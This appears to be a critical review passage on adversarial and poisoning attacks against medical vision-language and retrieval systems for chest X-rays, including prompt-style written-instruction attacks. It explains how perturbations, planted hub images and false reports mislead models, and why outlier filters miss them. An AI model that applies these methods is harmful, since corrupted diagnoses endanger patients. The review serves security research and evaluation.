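The headline result describes the best of four combinations of task and language model at the largest budget, 32/255, which lets each pixel move by an eighth of the range from black to white. The mean for that combination exceeds 90% only at this budget, and it doesn't measure whether a radiograph altered that much still looks ordinary. The other three combinations have means of 82% to 83% at the same budget, and the mean over all twelve combinations of task, language model and retriever is 85%.

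The results for MONET are the best evidence that the attack steers retrieval. The attack rarely works at 2/255 but usually works at 32/255. The dip from 63% to 57% may be chance, since a rate measured on 100 images has a standard error of about five points. It could also occur because a larger budget can let the attacker fit the surrogates more closely without helping on the target. Shang and colleagues also counted the pneumonia reports that the system retrieved. The count rose with the budget for MONET and BiomedCLIP, so at least part of the effect came through retrieval.

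The attack on PMC-CLIP works almost every time, even when no pixel changes by more than two grey levels. Shang and colleagues conclude that this encoder is especially fragile, but its similarity to the surrogates could also explain the result. They state that the surrogates' architectures differ completely from those of the targets, yet they list PMC-CLIP with the same type of image encoder as three of the four surrogates, while MONET and BiomedCLIP have different types. Finlayson and colleagues also found strong transfer when surrogate and target shared an architecture. Shang and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effect of a shared architecture from fragility specific to PMC-CLIP.

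It is also unclear how many films' readings would have changed after any small disturbance. Shang and colleagues compared Medusa with two older methods that combine several surrogates, ENS and SVRE. Against BiomedCLIP, ENS succeeded for 26% to 31% of images at every budget. Its success rate did not rise even when the budget was sixteen times as large, so the attack was probably not doing much to steer retrieval. Perhaps a quarter of the films were borderline for this retriever, and random noise would have changed their readings too. Random noise of the same size would have been an easy control, but Shang and colleagues report none. The doubt is greater for PMC-CLIP, where ENS reached 96% to 99%. On MONET, ENS never got above 4%.

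The comparison with ENS may also overstate the importance of Medusa's techniques. As Shang and colleagues adapted it, ENS only lowers the similarity between the image and its true report. But an attack succeeds only if the system reports one particular disease, and an image moved away from its true report won't necessarily end up near that disease. At 8/255 on MONET, ENS succeeded for 2% of images and Medusa for 63%. Much of that gap may be simply because Medusa moves images toward a target and ENS doesn't.

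An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method and repeated the attack, points the same way. With LLaVA-Med at 8/255, the success rates were:

| Version | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 89% | 58% | 59% |
| Without the general surrogate | 92% | 62% | 63% |
| Without either | 84% | 51% | 55% |

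The penalty and the general surrogate together add 11 to 14 points. Without them, the attack still does far better than ENS on MONET, presumably because of the loss or the two-stage optimisation, which the ablation didn't test separately.

All these figures concern false alarms. Nobody altered a film with pneumonia so that the system would fetch normal reports, although a missed pneumonia could delay treatment. The loss would work the same way with the normal and pneumonia reports swapped, but the success rate could be quite different. Raising a false alarm may be easier than hiding disease if retrieval already favours reports of disease without tampering, as it did in the pilot by Idoko and colleagues.

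Shang and colleagues also tested four kinds of preprocessing that might destroy a perturbation before the image reaches the encoder. With LLaVA-Med, Medusa still succeeded on 52% of images after random resizing and padding, 55% after reducing the number of grey levels, 57% after learned compression and 43% after purification by a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it. The paper doesn't state which retriever or budget these figures are for, and success rates without a defence range from 14% to 99%, so it is unclear how much each defence helped.

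### Why chest X-rays crowd together

An attacker who alters a stored image has to bring its embedding close to those of future queries. The difficulty depends on how the encoder spreads chest X-rays through the embedding space.

Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured this spread. They scaled every embedding to length 1, averaged the embeddings in a collection and took the length of the average, R. If all the embeddings point the same way, R is 1. If they point in all directions equally, they cancel and R is near 0. For images they found:

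| Images | Encoder | R |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | SigLIP (general) | 0.974 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | CLIP (general) | 0.970 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | BiomedCLIP (medical) | 0.910 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | MedSigLIP (medical) | 0.735 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO-QA) | CLIP (general) | 0.691 |

R is the average cosine similarity between an image and the centre of its collection, and R² is the average cosine similarity between two images drawn at random. In CLIP, two random chest X-rays therefore have a similarity of about 0.94 on average, against 0.48 for two everyday photographs. This is unsurprising, since almost every chest X-ray shows the same ribs, heart and diaphragm in the same places, and CLIP learned mostly from pictures that differ far more from one another. Encoders with medical training, especially MedSigLIP, spread the X-rays out more.

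Crowding occurs in more than one encoder. *MediConfusion* (2024) collected pairs of medical images that BiomedCLIP places close together, and found that the pairs were also close in CLIP and in the encoder of RadFM, a model trained on radiology images. An attacker who knows that two images are close in one embedding space can often expect them to be close in another.

The crowding makes it harder to get a planted image retrieved, because every query already has many genuine X-rays very near it and the planted image has to outrank them. An image placed exactly at the centre would have an average similarity of 0.97 to a CLIP query, only slightly above the 0.94 of a random stored X-ray. The system fetches the closest X-rays among thousands, and many of those will be closer to the query than the centre is.

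The crowding of X-ray embeddings also helps an attacker predict roughly where future queries will lie. The attacker can then cover that region with a modest number of planted images.

### One photograph for thousands of searches

The basic technique comes from work on ordinary photographs. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points, called "hubs", tend to lie unusually close to many others, which has long been a problem for search engineers. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) created hubs deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and used projected gradient ascent to make one photograph's embedding more similar to that average, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They then added the photograph to a gallery of 5,000 images and searched the gallery with 25,000 captions. The altered photograph ranked first for more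 than 21,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub.

The attacker in this experiment had the encoder's weights and a small sample of typical searches, but needed no knowledge of the gallery. Methods for countering natural hubs didn't stop altered images aimed at one topic. They may also fail in a collection of chest X-rays, where every entry and every query concerns the same topic.

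The success rate, however, doesn't carry over to radiographs. The searches were texts and the gallery held images, and matching models tend to place texts and images in separate regions of the embedding space, as Restrepo and colleagues confirmed for all four encoders they studied. A photograph altered so that its embedding falls in the text region may be closer to almost any caption than the genuine photographs are. This probably explains much of why the hub was retrieved for so many searches. When the queries are images too, they share a region with the genuine images, and the planted image has to be closer to the query than the genuine images near it.

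### Planting X-rays that future patients will retrieve

M3Att (Yang et al., 2026) applies the idea to medical systems that find the stored images closest to a query image and give the language model the reports for those images. The attacker doesn't know the queries, but can add a few entries to the knowledge base and has a sample of images like those in it.

The attacker sorts the sample into 40 clusters of similar images and computes a target for each from the images nearest its centre. A single average of the whole sample would be a poor target, because many genuine X-rays lie closer to any given query than the overall centre does. For each cluster, the attacker picks an X-ray that already lies near the target and alters it, with a budget of 16/255, to raise its cosine similarity to the target. The 40 altered entries made up less than 1% of the knowledge base in every test.

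Yang and colleagues counted how often the system retrieved at least one altered entry. On IU-Xray, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports, and with CLIP as the encoder, an altered entry ranked first for 32.6% of queries. At least one was among the top three for 60.7% and among the top five for 75.9%, although altered entries made up less than 1% of the collection. But it took 40 images to reach a third of the queries, whereas a single altered photograph reached more than four fifths of the captions in the hub experiment. One altered image that Yang and colleagues followed went from appearing in the top five for 0.01% of queries to 5%.

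As the number of altered entries grew, more queries retrieved them, and when they made up 8% of the knowledge base, nearly every query retrieved at least one. Larger pixel changes and more clusters each helped the attack at first, then made little difference. Yang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limited number of recurring views and disease patterns in medical collections.

Their threat model is less consistent than their results. It gives the attacker no access to the model's weights or the retriever's output, but the white-box version of the attack needs the weights, and the black-box version needs similarity scores to estimate gradients. This matters little if the hospital uses a public encoder. If the encoder is private, the attacker would need a way to submit images and read the resulting embeddings or scores.

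The study tested three general-purpose encoders: CLIP, SigLIP and BGE-VL. In measurements by Restrepo and colleagues, CLIP and SigLIP place chest X-rays closest together in embedding space. MedSigLIP spreads them out much more, which would leave more space between a planted image and the genuine images it competes with, but the attack would also have to move the planted image farther. Nobody has reported how well the attack works on MedSigLIP.

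### How much harm a planted image does

An attacker who gets a system to retrieve an altered image must also falsify the report that belongs to it to put the patient at risk. The language model receives that report, and if it is accurate, the model has only been given a less relevant case.

Yang and colleagues tested the altered images, which get entries retrieved, separately from the false reports, which mislead the models. When they kept the altered images but restored the original reports, the models' performance recovered. It also recovered when they attached the false reports to unaltered images near the cluster centres, because the system retrieved those reports less often.

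The false reports keep the style and most of the content of the originals but change judgements on which radiologists might reasonably disagree. Yang and colleagues chose this approach because capable models tend to notice and correct blatant errors. They also asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the false reports among 200 texts. The readers' average F1 score, which penalises both missed fakes and originals wrongly marked as false, was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were false and 0.09 when only two were.

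The fakes may be easier to spot than these scores suggest. A reader who flags 21 texts, including one of the two fakes, scores 0.09, but with so few fakes the reader has little chance to score well. The test also covered only the texts. No expert looked at the altered X-rays, so the test provides no evidence about whether they look plausible.

Yang and colleagues report that the attack reduced the whole system's "utility" by an average of 8.78%. They averaged over five language models, including GPT-5 and LLaVA-Med, and over tasks such as answering questions about X-rays, writing reports and classifying tissue slides. The systems retrieved one case per query. If they retrieved five, an altered entry would appear more often, but the model would also draw on four other cases, and the study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

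The scale needs some care as well. For questions with fixed options and for classification, Yang and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 100%:

scaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 50% on yes-or-no questions, so each point of real accuracy counts as two points of scaled accuracy. For example, when GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images with SigLIP as the retriever, the attack lowered its scaled accuracy from 77.8% to 71.7% and its real accuracy from 88.9% to 85.9%. Three more errors per hundred answers would matter in a busy hospital, but the six-point drop in scaled accuracy makes the effect look larger than it is.

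An average also hides how unevenly the harm falls, because most patients' queries don't fetch a false entry and are unharmed. For queries that did fetch one, GPT-4o's real accuracy on yes-or-no questions about IU-Xray was about 81%. It was about 95% with a clean knowledge base and 84% with no retrieval, so these patients would have been better off without retrieval. The comparison is rough, because the affected queries are those near cluster centres and may be easier or harder than the others.

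### Filters that look for planted entries

A hospital could try to remove planted entries from its knowledge base or from the results of a search. Yang and colleagues tested seven simple filters on IU-Xray with CLIP. The figures are the percentages of queries for which at least one altered entry still got through:

| What the filter removes | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.6 | 60.7 | 75.9 |
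| Very dense or sparse groups of images | 30.9 | 57.9 | 72.9 |
| Very dense or sparse groups of texts | 33.3 | 61.8 | 75.9 |
| Entries whose image and text match poorly | 29.9 | 50.8 | 57.9 |
| Texts with improbable wording | 30.7 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Outliers among the fetched items | 29.6 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| Items with unusually high similarity | 25.2 | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Items with low similarity | 32.6 | 58.9 | 73.2 |

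Most of these filters look for outliers, but the attack places altered X-rays near the centre of a cluster of genuine ones, so the filters miss them. A filter that removed everything near the cluster centres would also discard the most representative cases in the collection.

The check on image and text lowered the top-five success rate by nearly a quarter, from 75.9% to 57.9%, though Yang and colleagues describe the rate as largely unchanged by filtering, which is true of most of their other results. This check compares each image with its report, and the attack weakens that match by moving the image's embedding towards the cluster centre while the report still describes the original film with some details changed. The check uses CLIP, which is not a medical model and matches X-rays to reports only crudely. A medical matching model might do better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.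 They also didn't report how many genuine entries each filter removed.

### Poisoning in bulk

An attacker can also corrupt a knowledge base without computing a gradient. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MedThreatRAG, a set of attacks on systems that accept new entries from users or automatic feeds. The attacker can use a language model to write false captions for genuine X-rays, use an image generator trained on radiographs to produce synthetic X-rays, or pair an image with a report that contradicts it.

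They tested LLaVA-Med on questions about IU-Xray images. Its F1 score was 58.0 without retrieval and 79.0 with a clean knowledge base. With 15% or 35% poisoning, it fell to:

| False material | 15% | 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| Texts only | 60.4 | 53.7 |
| Images and texts | 59.3 | 51.4 |

The paper's discussion gives 47.08 as the lowest F1 score, but its table lists that number as the precision. False texts did much more damage than false images, and adding false images to false texts did only slightly more. This agrees with the ablation of M3Att, although the methods are very different. At 35%, false texts alone made the model score lower than it did without retrieval.

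These results don't quite show what an attacker can do without gradients, because Zuo and colleagues also give gradient-based versions of their attacks, which adjust the caption or the image to raise a chosen objective, and they don't report the two kinds of results separately. They also poisoned 35% of the entries, which they call "minimal" but a hospital might well notice. M3Att altered less than 1% and still put an altered entry among the top five for three quarters of the queries. Needing so few altered entries is the main advantage an attacker gains from access to gradients.

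## Attacks on the answer the model gives

An answering model such as MedGemma receives the X-ray itself along with the question. An attacker can therefore alter the X-ray to change the answer directly, whether or not the system also retrieves earlier cases. The update rule stays the same, but the objective L is now an answer loss, which measures the probability the model assigns to an answer the attacker has chosen.

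### From the words of the answer to the pixels

A language model writes one word at a time. (Strictly, it writes tokens, some of which are only parts of words.) At each position, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the image x, the question q and the words so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum. For an answer of T words, y₁ to y_T:

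L = Σ log p(y_t | x, q, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

L is 0 if the model is certain to write exactly this answer, and it becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. A targeted attack raises L for a false answer, and an untargeted attack lowers L for the right answer.

The attacker can compute L without having the model generate any text. The attacker feeds in the image, the question and the chosen answer together, then reads off the probability of each word given the ones before it. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) uses much the same procedure for a harmless purpose. It makes the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase, then uses the scores for the option letters at the next position to get the model's choice and confidence.

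The gradient runs back along the path that the image took forward. Write h for the image tokens that the language model receives in place of words. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂x

Backpropagation through the language model gives the first factor, which measures how each number in h would have to change to make the chosen answer more likely for this question. Backpropagation through the image encoder gives the second, which measures how each pixel affects those numbers. Their product gives the slopes used in the update rule. For a retrieval loss, backpropagation starts at the encoder's embedding and does not go through the language model.

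### "Is there a pneumothorax?"

As an invented example, suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.10. The attacker wants "No", so L is log 0.10, or −2.30. A perturbation of a few grey levels then raises the probability of "No" to 0.80. L is now −0.22, and a model that writes the most probable word answers "No".

With two possible answers, only the difference between their scores matters. Here, that difference has moved by about 3.6 in favour of "No", an average of less than 0.000005 for each of the 896 × 896 pixels in a MedGemma input.

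If the model always picks the likelier word, its answer flips when the probability of "No" passes 0.50. Many systems instead sample words according to their probabilities. If the attack had stopped with the probability of "No" at 0.40, such a system would deny the pneumothorax in four runs out of ten, but a test based only on the likeliest word would count the attack as a failure.

Suppose the attacker chooses a four-word denial, and the model gives its words probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, each conditional on the words before it. L is then −2.97, and the first word accounts for −2.30 of it. The slope of log p with respect to a word's own score is 1 − p, which is 0.90 for the first word and only 0.05 for the last. The attack therefore changes the pixels mainly to make the least likely word more probable, because grammar already makes the later words likely.

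A high total doesn't guarantee success. If the first word had a probability of 0.40 and the other three were nearly certain, L would be fairly high, at −0.92. But a model that picks the most likely word would still begin with "Yes" and never reach the other three.

### What the answer loss needs, and how far its effect reaches

A retrieval loss requires an image encoder and some target embeddings. The answer loss also requires the language model's weights and a guess at the question. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes whole-model attacks as effective but computationally demanding, and notes that most encoder-only attacks assume the target's encoder is the same as the attacker's or similar.

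Perturbations computed through a whole model may also work mainly against that model. In the same paper, images made on BLIP-2, a general-purpose model, worked particularly well against BLIP-2 but barely affected OpenFlamingo, another general-purpose model. On OpenFlamingo, they lowered one similarity score only from 0.243 to 0.227, whereas an encoder-only attack lowered it to 0.160 (lower means a stronger attack). The comparison probably favours the encoder-only attack, since OpenFlamingo uses a CLIP encoder of the same size as the paper's surrogate.

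An attacker can easily get the extra access for MedGemma because Google publishes all the weights. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* shows that an attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient if the service reveals its scores for the next word.

Rephrasing the question is a bigger obstacle. The answer loss depends on the question, so a film that makes the model answer "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" may not do so when the doctor asks whether there is air around the lung. This problem does not affect a system that retrieves by image alone, which fetches the same wrong reports however the doctor words the question. MedGemma's encoder processes the image without the question, so h is the same for both wordings. If the perturbation makes h resemble that of a film without a pneumothorax, it should mislead the model under either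 wording. But if it exploits how the language model handles one particular sentence, a new wording may undo it.

In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tried to make perturbations that still work when the prompt changes. They gave the model adjustable text context and ran two opposing searches, one for the context that best resisted the attack and one for an image that misled the model even with that context. They also altered the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make up the picture, instead of changing individual pixels. Across three medical models and four sets of questions, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 62% for an earlier method.

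The earlier method's 62% may be more telling than the 67%, because it suggests that changing the prompt is a weak defence even against a simpler attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models* (Hanif, 2025) also concludes that one perturbation can change a model's output across diverse prompts. The 67% is an average that doesn't separate chest X-rays from other images.

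A test with several prompts also needs a control, because a new wording can change the answer even when the image has not been attacked. Medghalchi et al. (2026) attack ultrasound models by changing only the prompt. For chest X-rays, Lotfinia et al. tried a terse version of their questions without the instruction to answer in one word, and LLaVA-Med gave a usable yes or no in only 1.5% of 452 cases. A researcher who counted any answer other than the original as a successful attack would have counted nearly all of these cases.

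In a long report, one wrong finding tends to lead to others, because the model bases each word on what it has already written. For example, *Grounding-Driven Attack* asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for a diagnosis first and then for its confidence and findings. The model diagnosed lung opacity on the original X-ray. After the image was altered, it diagnosed COVID-19 with high confidence and described patchy "ground-glass" opacities (a faint haze) towards the edges of both lungs.

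GPT-4.1 may have written the diagnosis and then taken the findings from the prompt, which had already listed ground-glass opacities and peripheral infiltrates in both lungs as the signs of COVID-19. The perturbation therefore need not have added anything resembling these findings to the image. To a doctor, the answer still looks like a diagnosis supported by evidence.

A retrieval attack can supply a complete false report for the model to copy. If an attacker instead raises the probability of a few chosen words, the model still writes the rest of the report, which may contradict those words.

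### Tests on scans, slides and skin photographs

The clearest white-box test of a current medical model involved no chest X-rays. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used 18 cases of confirmed cancer, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, tissue slides, endoscopy and skin photography. They attacked MedGemma with its own gradients, using PGD and other optimisation methods. They also made perturbations on three surrogates (OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP) and tried them on four models, and separately tested written instructions of the kind that Clusmann and colleagues had used. The attack success rates were:

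| Target | Own gradients | Perturbation from surrogates | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | over 80% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | – | 44% | 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | – | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 6% | 48% |

Perturbation attacks with access to MedGemma's own gradients fooled it in more than twice as many cases as attacks that used the surrogates. A hospital that runs an unmodified MedGemma should expect the higher success rate.

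The differences between the commercial models are much less certain. If each case counts once, GPT-5's 44% is eight of 18 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 66%. Claude 4 Sonnet's one case gives an interval of about 1% to 26%. MedGemma's 37% isn't a whole number of cases out of 18, so the rates probably pool several attempts per case, perhaps one for each surrogate. More attempts on the same 18 patients would narrow these intervals only a little.

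Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to written instructions. Another possible explanation is that MedGemma, which is much smaller than the commercial models, is worse at reading and following text in an image. All four models may also have missed some of these cancers without an attack, as did the models that Clusmann and colleagues tested.

Evidence on whole reports comes from CT. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked two models that write reports on three-dimensional chest scans. They could make the models leave out high-risk findings, such as nodules, and invent findings that weren't there. This shows that such attacks are possible, but not that they usually work. The attack also changed the text prompt accompanying the scan, which a patient who uploads an image usually can't control. A CT volume also contains many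 more values than a single radiograph, so an attacker can combine more small changes.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025), which covers questions about eight types of medical image, also reports that the accuracy of ordinarily trained models collapses under PGD.

### Tests on chest X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes attack research on chest X-ray models as "comparatively limited". Two studies from 2026 do report separate results for chest X-rays and answering models, each on 100 films. Both made the altered images with encoders and tried them on models whose weights they hadn't used, so neither is a test of the answer loss itself. (Medusa also changed LLaVA-Med's finished reports, but through retrieval.)

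*Grounding-Driven Attack* tested equal numbers of chest X-rays from four categories: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. It used a CLIP encoder to disrupt the image features that matched a description of the picture, then asked GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 got 61% of the altered X-rays wrong, which the paper reports as the attack success rate.

The 61% figure is hard to interpret because any wrong category counted toward it. Random guessing among the four categories would be wrong on 75% of the films. GPT-4.1 would probably have made some of the errors without the attack. The categories also overlap, since COVID-19 pneumonia appears as opacities in the lung, and the paper concedes that lung opacity and COVID-19 are already hard to tell apart.

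*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called MedFocusLeak. The attacker asks a language model for a believable false diagnosis, draws that text on a blank white image, and jointly adjusts the image and text to produce a target. A segmentation program then marks the region of the medical image that matters for the diagnosis, and the attacker alters only patches outside it so that four CLIP encoders place the medical image closer to the target. The attack resembles the written instruction, except that the text exists only as a direction in the embedding space, where a doctor can't read it.

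A second objective works on attention, the weights with which a language model draws on different parts of the image. If A_f is the total attention on the diagnostic region and A_b the total on the altered background, the attacker lowers

log A_f − log A_b

so that the model relies more on the background. This term raised the attack's score against the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL from about 0.55 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is best for the attacker.

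Under the attack, BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model, chose a wrong class for more than 90% of the 100 chest X-rays. Any wrong class again counted as a success, so some of these errors may not come from the attack.

### A flipped letter, a changed finding, a dangerous report

Success rates for attacks on answers combine several kinds of harm. The mildest, and the easiest to count, is a change in the letter the model prefers on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.03, B 0.02, and words that begin an ordinary sentence the other 0.95. A test that compares only the letters treats this as 60% against 40%, and a slight change can reverse it, even though a doctor would have read a sentence that began with neither letter. Hao and Floresca reduce this problem by making the model begin its answer with an opening phrase before they read the scores.

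Changing a finding is more relevant to clinical use, but many models get findings wrong without any attack. *HalluCXR* (2026) counted the findings that six models invented or missed on unaltered chest X-rays. The models missed 71.2% of pneumothoraces and 75.0% of fractures. They also invented common findings, such as lung opacity (29.6%) and pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung (28.2%).

At these rates, such models would miss about 71 of 100 pneumothoraces even without an attack. If they missed 95 after an attack, the reported success rate would be 95%, but the attack would have caused only 24 of the errors, assuming the models still missed the first 71. Those 24 are 83% of the 29 films that the models had read correctly, so the attack would still be strong. Researchers could avoid counting the original errors as successes by attacking only the films that a model already reads correctly.

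Ghosh and colleagues tried to grade the harm by giving a language model the original and altered outputs and asking it to reward subtle changes to important diagnostic details and penalise irrelevant ones. Their main results multiply this score by a measure of how similar the altered image is to the original. For InternVL, an open general-purpose model, 0.79 times 0.85 gives 0.67. The product is convenient for ranking attacks, but anyone who reads it as an attack success rate (the share of images that misled the model) will misjudge the risk.

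The comparison with earlier attacks also needs checking. Ghosh and colleagues report a combined score of 0.408 for GPT-5, nearly twice the 0.225 they give for the strongest earlier method. But their table lists one earlier method at 0.330, and 0.408 is about a quarter higher than that.

A misleading report is dangerous if it would change the patient's care. Irshad and colleagues define an attack as one that makes the report omit or invent something serious enough to cause a missed diagnosis or a needless biopsy. Two examples from Ghosh and colleagues would meet this definition. In one, the attack changed a report of a possible tumour on a brain scan to a report of a normal brain. In the other, it changed a possible mole-like growth on the skin to a suspected melanoma. Three medical interns also rated how much the attacks changed the text, giving MedFocusLeak an average of 3.94, compared with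 3.3 and 3.1 for two earlier attacks.

Counting changed words would not distinguish these harms. Deleting "no" from a sentence about pneumothorax reverses the finding, while rewriting a description of the ribs may change twenty words without affecting the meaning. *CoRPA* (2025) avoids this problem by converting each chest X-ray report into a list of clinical concepts, accounting for negation, and then changing entries in the list.

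However, *CoRPA* generates a new radiograph from each changed report, so the correct reading presumably changes too, as it did with the CT-GAN scans. The list of concepts would be more useful for scoring perturbed radiographs, where the correct reading stays the same.

Even with a fixed list of findings, harm depends on the direction of the error, which a single success rate covering both directions does not show. A false "No" to the pneumothorax question could lead a doctor to send home a patient with a collapsing lung, whereas a false "Yes" would more likely lead the doctor to look at the film again, which may expose the error.

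### Models that look robust because they ignore the film

A model that ignores the image can score higher on a robustness test than one that uses it. Experiments by Lotfinia and colleagues show how easily this could happen with chest X-rays.

One group of questions covered 452 cases, and the finding was present in all of them. A model that always answers "Yes", as LLaVA-Med did, scores 100% on these questions. If an attacker tried to change its answers to "No" and failed, its accuracy under attack would also be 100%. On a set with equal numbers of present and absent findings, the same model would score 50% before and after the failed attack, which would show that its answers didn't depend on the images.

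A language model can also do well on such questions without an image. The text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on these cases, 4.5 points more than Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that used the image. On questions that required the image, Gemma 4 was ahead by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on present findings and accuracy on absent findings.

When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiograph with a photograph of a cat, the models at the two extremes were LLaVA-Med, which still gave all the answers it had gotten right with the radiograph, and Gemma 4, which mostly declined to answer, usually on the grounds that the picture showed no chest.

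Other models use the image but rely heavily on the question. Blacking out the region where radiologists had marked the finding changed only 33.5% of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers, compared with 15.3% when an equal area in a comparable place was blacked out. The marked region therefore mattered, but most answers stayed the same when it was hidden.

It can be similarly hard to change the answer by attacking the pixels. Suppose the wording of a question strongly favors "Yes" and the film adds only a little to the score for that answer. The attacker has to do more than cancel the film's contribution, because the wording would still favor "Yes" without it. If the attack fails, the failure is due more to the wording than to the robustness of the image encoder.

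*Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* tests attacks on the image in a system that also receives text. The system's accuracy stayed high under moderate perturbations, possibly because the text already contained the answer. The paper's examples of the text include a radiologist's findings and conclusions, such as "No acute pulmonary disease", which would leave a model little need for the X-ray. An attack on the text succeeded by replacing words with clumsy synonyms, so that one report described the lungs as "brighten".

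A model that doesn't react to ordinary changes in an image can still be vulnerable to a gradient attack. Hao and Floresca tested radiology questions, skin photographs and retinal images, gradually blurring the images or adding random noise until the share of confident, correct answers fell to what always giving the same answer would score. At that point, MedGemma still gave a definite answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of damage, although it could decline to answer. Yet aligned changes, computed from MedGemma's own gradients, misled it in most of Shiroshima and Takemoto's cases.

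The same caution applies to LLaVA-Med. Its probability of "Yes" may have varied from film to film even though its answer never did, and an attacker needs only that variation to compute a gradient. Swapping in other patients' films tests the model only on images that occur in practice, whereas projected gradient ascent might find artificial images that make it answer "No".

Researchers can separate the two explanations by running both tests on the same questions. A model that changes its answer for a film with the opposite label but not for a perturbed one shows evidence of robustness. A model that changes its answer for neither may simply have ignored the film. The results also depend on which finding the questions ask about. When shown a film with the opposite label, the four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled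 with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, so a test made up mostly of atelectasis questions could make those three look hard to attack.

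## What it means for an altered X-ray to look plausible

Researchers who attack medical models tend to describe the altered images as imperceptible, visually identical or clinically plausible. These words can stand for three different claims:

- The budget claim: no pixel differs from the original by more than the perturbation budget ε.
- The similarity claim: the altered image scores as close to the original on a measure meant to approximate human vision.
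- The clinical claim: a radiologist accepts the altered image as a real radiograph and reads it as before.

Of the three claims, only the clinical one takes a radiologist's time to check. Researchers often check one of the other two and then write as though they had established the clinical one. Yang and colleagues say their perturbations leave the "clinical semantics" of a film unaltered, but the limit they set is a maximum change of 16 grey levels. Ghosh and colleagues require the altered image to stay within a set distance of the original and to keep its modality, so that a chest X-ray remains a chest X-ray. Neither condition concerns what the film shows about the patient.

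The clinical claim is that an altered X-ray looks real and still supports the same diagnosis, but an image can meet one condition without the other. The CT-GAN scans looked real but changed the diagnosis. Pasting a computed patch onto an X-ray leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but the image no longer looks ordinary.

### What SSIM, LPIPS and FID compare

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two versions of an image through a small window that slides across both. At each position it compares the average brightness, the contrast, and the pattern of light and dark. The final score is the average over all positions, and two identical images score 1. Where the average brightness in the window stays the same, the formula reduces to

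SSIM = (2·cov + c) / (var₁ + var₂ + c)

Here var₁ and var₂ are the variances of the pixel values in the two versions, cov is their covariance, and c is a constant, usually about 58.5 for images with 256 grey levels.

In a patch of dark lung, the pixel values might have a standard deviation of 3 grey levels. If an attacker moves every pixel up or down by 4 in a pattern unrelated to the picture, the variance rises from 9 to 25, the covariance stays at 9, and the SSIM score is 76.5 / 92.5, or 0.83. Over the ribs, where the standard deviation might be 30, the same change gives 0.99. SSIM therefore drops more when grain is added to smooth areas, which is roughly where people notice it.

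LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds the original and altered X-rays into a neural network and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. Its developers chose the weights for these comparisons to match people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a greater difference.

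The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how much the collections differ in the averages of those numbers and in how the numbers vary together. It doesn't compare each X-ray with its own altered version, so if the only change were that patients' X-rays had been swapped within a collection, the FID would be exactly 0.

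All three measures can miss the erasure of a faint pneumothorax. Often the only sign of one is a thin white line at the edge of the collapsed lung, with no lung markings beyond it. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, about 2,200 of the roughly 262,000 11-pixel windows used to calculate SSIM would contain part of a line 200 pixels long. Even if erasing the line cut SSIM to 0.5 in each of those windows, the score for the whole image would still be 0.996.

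The networks behind LPIPS and FID were trained on everyday photographs, which contain nothing like a thin line at the edge of a lung. The people whose judgements shaped LPIPS were also comparing photographs, not looking for disease. FID software usually shrinks each image to 299 × 299 pixels, which may remove a line one or two pixels wide before the comparison starts.

### Grain, a shifted film and a missing nodule

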